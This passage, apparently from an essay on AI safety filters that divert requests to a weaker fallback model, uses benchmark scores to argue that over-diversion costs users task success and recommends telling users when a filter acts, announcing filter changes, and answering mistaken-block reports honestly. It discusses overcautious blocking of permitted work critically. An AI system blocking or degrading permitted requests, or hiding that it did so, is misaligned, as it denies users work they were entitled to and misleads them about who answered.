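A filter that diverts tasks to another model can become more harmful when the main model improves, even if the filter stays the same. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a difference within the margin of error. A task diverted from Fable 5 to Opus 5 therefore probably had about the same chance of success. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so diverting a task from it to Opus 5 might nearly halve that chance.

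Users need to know when the filter has acted, which model answered, the broad reason, and whether they will pay for the blocked request. Anthropic's apps now tell users when they switch models, even when the cause is the company's once-hidden limits on frontier AI development. Willison (2026) welcomed this change but wished the company would drop those limits entirely. The operator should also announce filter changes and their dates so that outside testers know when their figures no longer apply.

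When a user reports a block as a mistake, the operator's reply should depend on what the rules say about the request. If the rules allow it, the operator should say so and add the request to the retraining examples. If the rules allow it only for verified users, the operator should explain how to apply for verification and how long that takes. If the rules block it for everyone, the operator should say so plainly, so that the user doesn't keep rewording it.
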